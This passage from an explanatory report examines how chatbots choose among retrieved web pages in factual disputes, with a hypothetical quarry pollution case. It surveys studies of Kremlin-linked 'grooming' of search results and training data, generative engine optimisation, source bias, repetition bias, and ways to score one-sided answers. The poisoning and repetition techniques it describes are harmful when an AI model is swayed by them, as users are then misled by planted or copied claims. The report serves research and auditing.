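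This test also counts against the data-void explanation, because the state-linked sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. A Russian-language search on Latvian politics probably finds one-sided coverage rather than none, so the Latvian study is a closer parallel to the quarry than any experiment with a search term that has little or no coverage.

The results look far worse in GDI's test, where testers asked Claude and Mistral about claims chosen because they appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but hardly anywhere else. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70% of them. When repeating a claim, Mistral stated it as fact 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude.

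The 70% should be read with the same care as NewsGuard's 33%. One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, noted that every report it found came from Russian state media, and said it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counts answers like this as repeating the claim, although it is hard to see how a model with only those pages could answer better. Asked the same question eight times, Mistral gave four kinds of answer, ranging from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

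The think tank Demos studied a single publisher, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which is under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models. Roughly one in six supported or strengthened the foundation's claims, and 52% refuted them. Another 31% used its narratives without mentioning the source. These unattributed answers are easy to overlook in a test that only checks whether an answer is true.

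### Grooming and data voids together

Alyukov and colleagues present grooming and data voids as rival explanations. They argue that successful grooming would bring Pravda links into answers to every kind of question, but the links appeared only in answers to narrow ones. The network also translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not the Western press covers it. A campaign designed to exploit data voids would presumably choose its subjects more carefully.

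But a publisher that copies everything doesn't need to seek out subjects that nobody else has covered, because some of its millions of pages will cover them anyway. Such a page would exist because of grooming, and the model would use it because of the data void. The two explanations are compatible, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue treats them that way when it describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't entirely dismiss the possibility.

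Their audit counts against NewsGuard's stronger claim that volume alone distorts how chatbots present the news in general. On the three well-covered questions, the chatbots never linked to these articles, even though millions are published each year.

The distinction affects what a company should do, because blocking the network's sites would be enough if the network were the only cause. GDI tried something like this with Claude, using a list of 191 sites linked to hostile states. Search results from those sites fed into 30 of 34 answers without the list and only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34. The sample is too small to prove that blocking doesn't help, but the result is consistent with the idea that removing a bad page from a void doesn't put a better one in its place.

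All of these tests concern search. Grooming might also work through training data, but there is less evidence for that. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found content from the Pravda network in Common Crawl and got a major open model to reproduce some state-linked material nearly word for word, so the material has reached at least some training collections. Auditing chatbots with search switched on can't show whether training on this material has changed what models say about Ukraine.

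### Grokipedia, hot dogs and companies

In a case unrelated to Russia, the Guardian reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model, when asked about obscure topics but not when asked about famous ones. This can happen without anyone trying to influence ChatGPT. An encyclopedia that covers almost everything will have pages on subjects that few others have written about, while its pages on famous subjects compete with newspapers, universities and Wikipedia. The Guardian ran only a small journalistic test, but the pattern matches the one Alyukov and colleagues found.

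In February a BBC reporter wrote a single page on his own website, without a supporting network of sites, about a hot-dog-eating contest that had never taken place. Chatbots soon repeated it as fact. Like Guerra and colleagues' experiment, this shows that an invented claim can end up in an answer when nothing contradicts it. It can't show what would have happened if a few independent pages had contradicted the claim.

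Companies have an interest in these results because they want chatbots' answers to include their pages. Helping them do so is the aim of generative engine optimisation, a trade that grew out of search engine optimisation. One early paper, cited by Guerra and colleagues, reported that adding citations could raise the presence of a page ranked fifth in the results by up to 115%. Guerra and colleagues' own analysis of ChatGPT's logs found that it was more likely to fetch and cite pages with statistics and precise terminology, and less likely to fetch and cite pages stuffed with keywords.

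In their data-void experiment, however, such features made no detectable difference. When only one page covers a subject, a model has no other page to pick, regardless of how that page is written. The techniques may matter more for a question like the one about the quarry, where the model must choose among pages from the company, the campaign and the county.

There is much less evidence on how often companies and interest groups publish with chatbots in mind, or how well this works in real disputes. The audits concentrate on Russia partly because NewsGuard and others keep catalogues of Russian false claims that testers can turn into questions, and no such catalogue exists for disputes over quarries. Much of what interest groups publish also isn't false, so a test that counts falsehoods would miss its influence.

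### Asking about the quarry with search on

A tester can reuse the questions from the closed-book test with search switched on. The disagreements between the audits suggest keeping the results for neutral and loaded wordings separate, because a single total would hide the effect of wording, as NewsGuard's did. They also suggest repeating the questions over several days, because a single attempt can mislead, as Mistral's eight answers about Volnoye show, and because search results change.

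For each answer, the tester saves the date, the links and, where the system shows them, the search queries and the pages it fetched. Links alone aren't enough to identify where a claim came from, so the tester also looks for the unusual details used in the closed-book test. If an answer mentions 61 days of blasting without a link, for example, the tester can still trace the number to the press release. When an answer links to three newspapers that all reprinted the release, the tester uses the map of the record to count them as one origin.

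The tester should record separately whether a claim appears, whether the answer names who made it, and whether the answer expresses any doubt. Most of the gap between 33% and 5% would be easier to interpret if the published results of both audits had included all three for every answer.

Suppose the answers keep repeating the campaign's account and never mention the county's water test. The tester can search for the test by its official wording, "nitrate exceedance", to see whether the search engine has the page. If it does, the tester can paste the county's report into the conversation and ask the neutral question again. If the model now mentions the two wells, the search probably failed to give it the report. If it still leaves them out, better search won't help, because the model relied on other pages even with the report in the conversation.

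## How models choose among the pages they retrieve

A model that retrieves both the county's report and the campaign's press release still has to settle on an answer. It might go by how closely each page matches the question, who published it, or how many pages make the same claim. Researchers have tested all three, mostly by giving models contradictory texts and recording which one the answer follows.

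### Relevance and signs of credibility

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early test in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They wrote contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. They then gave a model one paragraph arguing for yes and one arguing for no, showing each pair in both orders, and recorded which paragraph the model's answer agreed with. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the answer agreed with it.

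For every model except GPT-4, paragraphs that closely matched the question won much more often. When the team edited the paragraphs, adding a line that said the text was about the question, and quoted it, raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone either made no difference or lowered it. This suggests that a model could favor a campaign page headed "Did the quarry pollute our wells?" over a county report headed with a well number.

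Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models, but there are signs that the result has weakened. GPT-4, one of the strongest models tested, was already the exception. Guerra and colleagues found that ChatGPT was less likely to cite pages stuffed with keywords, although adding keywords was one of the edits that helped in 2024. However, they measured citations rather than answers.

Wan and colleagues also left out web addresses, so their models usually had no way to identify a paragraph's publisher. Their finding is about the style of a text, and is little evidence of whether models' choices depend on who wrote it.

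### Who published the page

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how the publisher influences 13 open models from four families. They used fictional claims and sources so that the claims could not be in any model's training data and the sources had no reputation. Each of the 7,440 test items consists of two small tables about a person, building, event or similar subject. The tables differ in one value, such as a person's nationality, and both values are equally plausible. The sources are government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals.

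The model had to choose answer A or answer B. The team recorded the probability it gave to each letter, first with no sources and then with a source named for each table:

preference = *P*(A, sources named) − *P*(A, no sources named)

Suppose a model gives the value in table A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. The researchers then attribute table A to a government agency and table B to a social media user, and the probability rises to 65%. The model's preference for the agency is the difference, 10 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes the effect of any tendency to pick that value regardless of its source, and showing the tables in both orders evens out any tendency to pick whichever comes first.

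Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Government sources ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government and newspapers to either kind of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title mattered little.

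Nothing in the tables showed which value was right, so the best answer was that the question couldn't be settled. When the team offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%. The ranking of sources stayed the same in 11 models.

This ranking should help the county's report, provided that the model recognises it as a government document. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) shows how that recognition can fail. One small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when shown the name, but only 53% when shown the account name @apfactcheck. A water test that appears under the address of a file-hosting service might lose its advantage in the same way.

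### Well-known names

A real publisher's reputation can affect a model's choice more than the text does. Khan and colleagues gave 12 models three articles about each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to pick one. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the models' choices followed the names.

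The same thing happens with citations. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (2025), Dai, Cao and colleagues asked five models about news events from 2024, giving them one left-leaning and one right-leaning article on each. All five cited the left-leaning outlets more often, but the gap was modest. Even the most lopsided model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave them only about 55% of its citations. Removing the outlets' names shrank the gap, and swapping them nearly reversed it. GPT-4o identified an article's leaning 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone, but only 64% of the time from the text, where guessing would give 50%.

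Telling the models to be unbiased had little effect in the first study and usually increased the gap in the second.

These preferences can lead a model to pass over a better option. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, several of them released in 2026, search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs of results in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and looked at cases where a model picked only one of the two. When the worse result came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the model typically picked the worse result 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it picked the worse result 2% of the time.

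Song and colleagues found that models sometimes justified a choice by assuming that a favoured shop would be cheap when the listing gave no price. Adding the same price to both listings weakened the preference by 3 to 28 percentage points in all five models they tested. So a model may rely on a publisher's reputation partly to make up for missing facts. If the same is true in disputes, a model would rely more on reputation when a search result mentions the county's report but cuts off before the nitrate readings.

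The models did not have to settle a disputed fact in any of these experiments, and most of the names they saw were familiar. A model probably hasn't seen the quarry's campaign group or the town's newspapers often enough in training to learn a preference about them, so the results for invented sources are the better guide to small disputes.

### Two copies against one

The preference for official sources is easy to overcome. Schuster and colleagues set a single table from a government agency against a social media claim that they repeated in different ways. They measured how far each version shifted the model's preference, compared with the same pairing without repetition.

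| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two copies, each from a different user | 33.9 |
| Two copies, both from the same user | 30.0 |
| One copy that names two users | 6.2 |

Every model favored the social media claim over the government agency's when the claim appeared in two copies, but the models still favored the agency's when a single copy named both users.

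A careful reader would instead count separate sources, giving some weight to a second user and none to a second copy. The models showed a very clear repetition bias, giving a great deal of weight to the second copy and little to the second user.

The shift is also large compared with the original preference. In the smallest Gemma model, the preference for government over social media was only 3.4 points, while repetition shifted it by 33.2. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, who tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

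Reprints on the web are rarely exact, so it matters whether rewording preserves the effect. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested this with real web pages on 1,635 disputed questions, without showing the models who had published the pages. For a sample of 200 questions, Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that all contradicted the answer the model had given without documents. Reworded versions of a single document changed the answer in 70 to 77% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 63 to 68% for different documents.

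That doesn't prove that repetition is more persuasive than variety. GPT-4o wrote the reworded versions, and its prose may have been clearer than paragraphs cut from web pages. At least for the largest model, different documents also worked better than reworded ones when there were only one or two. Given the result, though, a press release would probably still benefit from repetition even if each copy had a different headline and a trimmed paragraph.

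The effect was weaker when Naphade repeated the test after first giving the models one document for each answer, so that they saw both sides. The models changed their answers less often, and additional rewordings soon stopped making much difference. In the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, different documents now had more influence than rewordings, but in smaller models rewordings sometimes still had more.

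A duplicate may have no effect when the retrieved pages don't disagree. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which duplicating a retrieved item left the share of correct answers unchanged.

### Why an instruction wasn't enough

Schuster and colleagues tried to stop models from counting copies by asking them to identify the sources behind each answer and judge their credibility. The prompt added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." These instructions moved the models back towards the government agency, but usually not far enough to restore the original ranking.

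This is partly because the effect is so large. If a second copy shifts a preference by about 30 points, an instruction can undo much of the shift and still leave the model with the wrong preference. The instruction also helped less when the two copies came from different users, which is understandable because two users who agree are not obviously a case of "simple repetition". Twenty-four newspapers that print one press release would present the same difficulty, since a model would first have to detect that they had all copied it.

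Models may also be unable to identify what influences their answers. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model named the right one for only 26% of questions, with about nine documents to choose from. When Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, the answer in 38 of 195 comparisons was the reverse of the preference the model had shown when choosing between tables. So a chatbot's own explanation of why it relied on a page is weak evidence for anyone testing it.

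### Training a model to discount copies

Schuster and colleagues had more success with additional training. They made two versions of Gemma 3 4B, one of their smallest models. The first, called the teacher, stayed unchanged and answered questions in which each table appeared once. The second, called the student, received the same questions with one table repeated. They trained the student until its answers resembled the teacher's, which in effect taught it to ignore the extra copy.

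The training minimised this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × *D*(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

Here *D* measures the difference between two sets of answer probabilities. The second term penalises the student for reacting to a copy. The first term keeps the student from changing its answers to ordinary questions, because such changes would erase its preferences between sources along with the bias.

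The team trained the student on newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, which it had not seen in training. They also gave it an instruction to consider the credibility of sources. The results are averages over seven training runs, in percentage points:

| Government compared with | Shift caused by repetition, before | After | Preference for government, before | After |
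|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the first comparison, repetition bias fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. In the second, the bias fell by 78.3% and the preference for government grew.

This is a promising result from one small model. The "after" figures combine the training with the instruction, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the training. The repeated tables were also exact copies, which software could have deleted before they reached the model. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that deletion is much harder with real pages. They are right, but they haven't shown that their method works on a press release that 24 editors have altered in different ways.

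The training teaches a model to ignore a second copy, but not to give more weight to independent confirmation, such as a second laboratory testing the wells in the quarry dispute. Even before training, the models gave little weight to a second name. A model that treated both cases alike would be harder to fool with reprints but would also learn less from real confirmation.

### Would reasoning help?

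All of these figures come from a narrow kind of question. The models in Schuster and colleagues' study had to choose between two incompatible values in tables, without reasoning step by step or writing an explanation. The tables removed the differences in style that real pages always have. The tests were in English, and the models are now well behind the best available. The researchers say that other ways of questioning a model could produce different results.

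Reasoning is probably the most important of these limits, because many current chatbots reason before they answer. Some evidence suggests that reasoning helps. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gave three Qwen models the results of coin tosses, either as a full record or as a summary, and estimated how many tosses' worth of weight each model gave them. When the models answered directly, they gave a full record of 64 tosses the weight of 17 to 30 tosses, and a summary of 64 tosses the weight of 16 to 107. When they reasoned first, they gave both the weight of 58 to 67, so the form of the evidence made almost no difference.

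But coin tosses are easy to count, and the models didn't have to work out whether two records described the same tosses. Naphade, who used real documents, found that asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the probability of an answer by less than half a percentage point on average. His test probably underestimates what reasoning can do, because he asked for it only after the model had given a first answer. So it remains unclear whether a model that reasons from the start would recognise 24 reprints as one source.

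### Arguments for one side only

Search often returns pages that argue for a side rather than state a fact. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured how far such arguments move a model. They took 107 American controversies from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website, ranging from gun control to whether golf is a sport, and hundreds of arguments that people had written for each side. They worded the questions neutrally because they thought the wording in Wan and colleagues' study was likely to sway the answers. Each model answered with no arguments, with arguments for one side, with three arguments for one side and one for the other, and with equal numbers for both. Five models answered questions on all 107 issues, and four more on the ten most divisive.

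Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers about whether to take down historic statues show how strong the effect can be:

| Arguments supplied | Share of answers on the side with more arguments |
|---|---|
| None | Even split |
| Only for removal | 100% for removal |
| Three for removal, one against | 93.3% for removal |
| Only against removal | 97.2% against removal |
| Three against removal, one for | 59.4% against removal |

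The model had no settled position before it saw any arguments, and it then sided with whichever arguments it was shown. In other cases, models were harder to move. In 39% of the combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of the answers fell on one side before the model saw any arguments, and every model tested on the full set had some issues on which one-sided arguments didn't shift it at all. Llama 3.1 8B became 12 points more favourable to a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against a ban.

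Triedman and Shmatikov conclude that models are open-minded on most issues, but the overall scores are low enough to warrant some caution. A model could score up to 33 out of 100 if it completely reversed its answers whenever the arguments leaned the other way and kept its position when they were balanced. Scores on the full set were between 5 and 7, which suggests that complete reversals were uncommon. On the ten divisive issues, the most easily moved model, Grok 3, scored 10.6.

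Reading arguments could also remove a model's caution. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control in 83% of its answers when it had no arguments to read. It stopped refusing on such issues once it had some, whether they were one-sided or balanced. A developer who tests a model without search may therefore see a reluctance to take sides that disappears when the model reads search results.

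The quarry question is more like the one about statues than the one about gun control, because a model is unlikely to have a firm position on the wells before it searches. The model should therefore be easier to sway. But Triedman and Shmatikov studied matters of opinion, and a model might be more careful about a factual question, such as what polluted a well.

Their results also show that a single dissenting text can have a large effect. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, all of its answers were negative. After the researchers added one argument in favour, only 6.7% were. For eight of the nine models, a single opposing argument shifted the answers on at least one issue by more than 50 percentage points. The extra argument may have let a model return to the answer it would have given without the texts, which it couldn't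 do for an unfamiliar quarry.

### Thirty pages about a quarry

A chatbot may not read all forty pages. If a search returned ten of them at random, seven or eight would typically come from the campaign group. There would be a 25% chance that the county's report was among the ten, and a 30% chance that none of the four independent pages were. Real search engines don't choose at random, so these numbers only illustrate how easily the water test can be left out before the model chooses among the pages.

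If a model retrieves the county's report alongside seven pages from the campaign, six of them reprints in different newspapers, it could treat the reprints as agreement among six news organisations. Schuster and colleagues found that two copies of a claim from different users were enough to outweigh one government source. The quarry case may be worse in one respect, because models rank newspapers above social media users and closer to government sources.

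Extending the finding from two copies to six or thirty is an inference, and the effect may level off, as it did when Naphade gave models both sides. His findings and the health insurance example both suggest that retrieving the county's report at all would make a considerable difference. None of these researchers tested a case where one group had written three quarters of the pages and the publishers' names were visible.

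Like the training experiments with invented biographies, nearly all of these tests use incompatible answers. The county's finding is compatible with the campaign's, so the tests don't show whether repetition makes a model more likely to leave out a fact of this kind. That seems likely, because a short answer has room for only a few points and six pages make the same one.

A tester can check this by pasting the county's report and one copy of the press release into a new conversation, asking a neutral question about the wells, and repeating the process several times. The tester then adds reprints one by one, varies the order of the pages, and records when the two contaminated wells disappear from the answer. Repeating the series with the newspapers' names removed would show whether the model is responding to the names or just to the amount of text.

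## Judging whether an answer is one-sided

A tester who asks about the wells many times has to decide which answers are one-sided. Tone is a poor guide, because a calm answer with five links can leave out the county's water test and a blunt one can report it correctly. Comparing each answer, claim by claim, with the map of the record is more reliable.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

The judge writes down what a complete answer would contain before reading any of the model's answers, because omissions are otherwise easy to miss. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) did this in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, an audit of election information by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They compiled full answers from official sources, including deadlines and exceptions, before marking the chatbots' answers.

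The judge then takes each answer through four steps:

1. Split it into single claims, but keep each claim together with any words that say who made it.
2. Mark each claim against the mapped record. It is *established* if an independent source supports it and no other source disputes it, *contested* if sources disagree or only a party with a stake vouches for it, and *unsupported* if no page contains it. A party's own pages are enough to establish what that party says.
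3. Check whether the answer names the party behind each contested claim.
4. Go back to the list and note what the answer left out.

Naming a publication doesn't always tell readers which side a claim comes from. In September 2026, NewsGuard tested seven chatbots on election questions. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that looks like a local news outlet, but only one answer identified such a site as partisan. For the same reason, an answer should fail the attribution check if it credits the accusation against the quarry to a local paper that only reprinted the campaign's press release.

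Suppose a user asks what is known about pollution in the town's wells, and two models give these invented answers:

> Answer A: Many news outlets report that blasting at the quarry has polluted the town's wells with nitrate. The quarry blasted on 61 days in one year. The state has fined the company, which denies responsibility.

> Answer B: A county test found nitrate above the limit in 2 of 9 wells. The county did not identify the cause, which could be blasting residue or farm fertiliser. A campaign group blames the quarry, and the company denies responsibility.

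| Answer | Claim | Mark | Names the party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blasting polluted the wells | Contested | No, only "many news outlets" |
| A | The quarry blasted on 61 days | Contested | No |
| A | The state fined the company | Unsupported | Not applicable |
| A | The company denies responsibility | Established | Not needed |
| B | 2 of 9 wells exceeded the limit | Established | Not needed |
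| B | The cause is unknown and could be either source | Established | Not needed |
| B | The quarry is to blame | Contested | Yes |
| B | The company denies responsibility | Established | Not needed |

Answer A also leaves out the county's measurement, the uncertainty about the cause and the possible role of fertiliser. Its last few words make it look balanced, but it would be one-sided even if blasting did pollute the wells. Answer B leaves out only the court filing. That omission matters little unless the filing contains its own evidence.

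The judge should report the counts separately. Only one of Answer A's four claims is established. Adding six correct sentences about the town's history would raise that share from 25% to 70% without making the answer any fairer.

Only some omissions should count against an answer. De la Fuente and colleagues counted an answer as incomplete if a voter who followed it could run into trouble, such as having their ballot rejected. The same rule works for the wells, since a resident whose well is next to a fertilised field would want to know that fertiliser could be the cause.

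### ConflictScore

Comparing every claim with every page is slow, and software can do part of it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, had a language model split an answer into claims and label each retrieved page as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is in conflict if at least one page supports it and at least one contradicts it. The method then produces two scores, and lower is better for both:

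CS-C = claims in conflict / all claims

CS-R = average over all claims of [contradicting pages / (supporting pages + contradicting pages)]

A page that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, so pages from both sides can support a sentence that reports both views. In one example, four of an answer's six claims were in conflict, which gave a CS-C of 0.67 and a CS-R of 0.38. FActScore, an older measure, would have given the same answer a perfect score because it requires only one page to support each claim.

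The researchers tested the labelling on 2,293 examples from five existing datasets. Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled 93.5% of them correctly, catching 90.1% of the conflicts and raising a false alarm on 2.3% of the claims without one. On the contentious questions that Wan and colleagues had collected, the false alarm rate was 16.5%, though that set had only 79 claims without a conflict. The researchers attributed 28 of the 50 errors they reviewed to faulty labels in the original datasets. So a model can usually detect when pages disagree. The researchers did not test whether the two scores match a person's view of how fair an answer is.

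Liu and colleagues then used the scores to test whether asking for balance helps. They had three models write three-paragraph reports on 100 contentious questions, drawing on conflicting pages. One prompt didn't mention conflict, another asked for caution and all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules about hedging and naming sources.

| Model | CS-C, plain prompt | Asked for balance | Detailed rules |
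|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half the claims remained in conflict whatever the prompt, but the measure itself may explain some of this. A model that follows the detailed rules might write "A reports X; B reports Y". If the software splits that sentence and drops the attributions, it will find two one-sided claims. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation, which is why the scoring procedure above keeps attributions attached.

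Showing a model the conflicts in its own draft worked better than instructing it to weigh the evidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch false or misleading answers, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 84.9% with search results alone, 86.8% with added instructions to weigh the evidence, and 89.0% when it revised its answers after seeing the conflicts. Three other models improved by smaller amounts. Revising occasionally made an answer worse. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said chewing was illegal.

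### A perfect score for a one-sided answer

ConflictScore can register a disagreement only if both sides appear in the pages it receives. Suppose a model's whole answer is one claim about the quarry, and that the four independent pages neither support nor contradict it:

| Claim | Pages supplied | Support | Contradict | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blasting polluted the wells | 10 from the campaign | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
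| Blasting polluted the wells | 9 from the campaign, 1 from the company | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Blasting did not pollute the wells | 9 from the campaign, 1 from the company | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Blasting polluted the wells | All 40 | 30 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Blasting polluted the wells | All 40, each origin counted once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

An answer that states the accusation as fact scores 0, the best possible score, on both measures when all ten pages come from the campaign. Adding one page from the company raises CS-C to 1, so CS-C penalises the answer as soon as the other side appears at all. CS-R rises only to 0.1, but an equally overconfident answer in the company's favour would score 0.9 on it because the company published less.

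Adding the county's report to the ten campaign pages would not help, because the report doesn't contradict the accusation. The software might even count it as partial support, since it confirms that two wells contain too much nitrate. Neither score measures what an answer omits. Even an invented fine would not count as a conflict, because no page mentions it.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all pages equally. Grouping copies by origin would stop the campaign's reprints from dominating CS-R, as the last row shows. It would not help in the first row, where the model never retrieved the company's page. In that case, the judge has to score the answer against the mapped record instead of the retrieved pages.

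### Experts and election audits

Experts can notice that an answer leaves out an important fact even when no retrieved page contains it. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) recruited two groups of experts to assess eight free chatbots on 30 topics in 15 countries. One group wrote a short reference paragraph on each topic. The other used these paragraphs for orientation and scored the chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

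The answers generally sounded fair, with country averages for tone from about 4.0 to 4.6, but average balance scores fell as low as 3.38 in Peru and 3.50 in France and India. On French secularism, chatbots described the principle and the headscarf debates but often left out the laws of 2004, 2010 and 2021 that people were arguing about. On West Papua, they mentioned "long-standing tensions" without conveying how many allegations of abuse appear in local reporting. Answers tended to be less detailed where good documentation was local or scattered, as it is for the quarry.

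The study's overall score is the average of the four ratings, which can hide a lack of balance. An answer with 5 for neutrality, factuality and tone but 2 for balance still gets 4.25. Dragomir and colleagues also concede that different experts might have given different scores. With the quarry, it could be hard to find a local expert who hasn't taken a side, so a hydrologist from another county might be a better choice.

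The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit had the advantage of asking questions with checkable answers. In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues asked six chatbots 20 questions about each of ten American states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions for each state were about how to vote, and the other five contained a false or misleading claim.

In English, 71% of the answers about voting were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Most of the rest had the main point right but left out something a voter needed. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete. Whether an answer included an important detail could depend on how the question was worded. For example, Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can check the signature instead. When researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers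 mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the alternative. Similarly, a model that can describe the county's water test when asked about it may leave it out of a general answer about the wells.

Asking the same question in two languages can also reveal gaps, and Waight and colleagues used this method to look for slant towards a government. In the election audit, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and omissions accounted for about 64% of the drop. The chatbots refuted the false claims at almost the same rate in both languages, in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. A gap between languages can therefore mean that a model gave less information in one of them rather than that it took a side.

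De la Fuente and colleagues found no tendency to cite partisan sources, which seems to contradict NewsGuard's result. The difference is probably because they asked mostly about voting procedures, and election offices publish a great deal about those. Their study is also limited because they asked each question only once and reached five of the six chatbots through developers' interfaces, which may lack the instructions and safeguards of the consumer products.

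### Mirrored questions and the companies' own tests

A mirrored test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposite sides and compares the responses. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses for even-handedness, which means similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence for both sides. It also recorded refusals and whether each response acknowledged opposing views.

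These measures can give very different results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its responses. Two equally persuasive essays for opposite sides can pass an even-handedness test as a pair even if neither mentions the other's case, but a real user usually reads only one of them.

Anthropic has kept using the test. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests to write humorous stories and persuade the user of a position, so it is weak evidence of how the model reports facts.

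OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which cover each of 100 topics from five political perspectives, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. The GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers for personal opinions, escalation of the user's slant, dismissal of the user's view, unjustified refusals and "asymmetric coverage", which includes leaving out a legitimate perspective. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on emotional ones, and asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common forms of bias.

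OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure covers every kind of request, including recipes and code, so it isn't the rate for political questions. The evaluation left out web search, which is how the quarry campaign's pages would most easily reach an answer.

### What ordinary users notice

Some researchers ask the public to judge whether an answer is one-sided. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Prompting the models to be neutral made their answers seem less biased and more trustworthy.

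If opponents agree on whether an answer is neutral, that is useful evidence about whether its wording is slanted. But Hall points out that an answer can seem neutral to people without being correct, and vice versa. Raters also can't notice that an answer leaves out a fact they have never heard of, so supporters of the campaign and of the company might both accept an answer that omitted the county's test.

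The answer may also depend on who is asking. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users just before the American midterm elections and sent questions through the users' accounts. The team asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies then rated the slant of all four answers, with no indication of which had used memory. Because answers vary even when the setting stays the same, the team subtracted that variation from the difference between the two settings.

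In a preliminary analysis, memory had a small effect, adding about 0.1 points of difference on a seven-point scale, and on average the answers moved towards the user's own party. The effect seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone hardly changed. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Because of memory, a tester with a fresh account may see a slightly different answer about the wells from the one a campaign member sees.

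### From famous controversies to obscure ones

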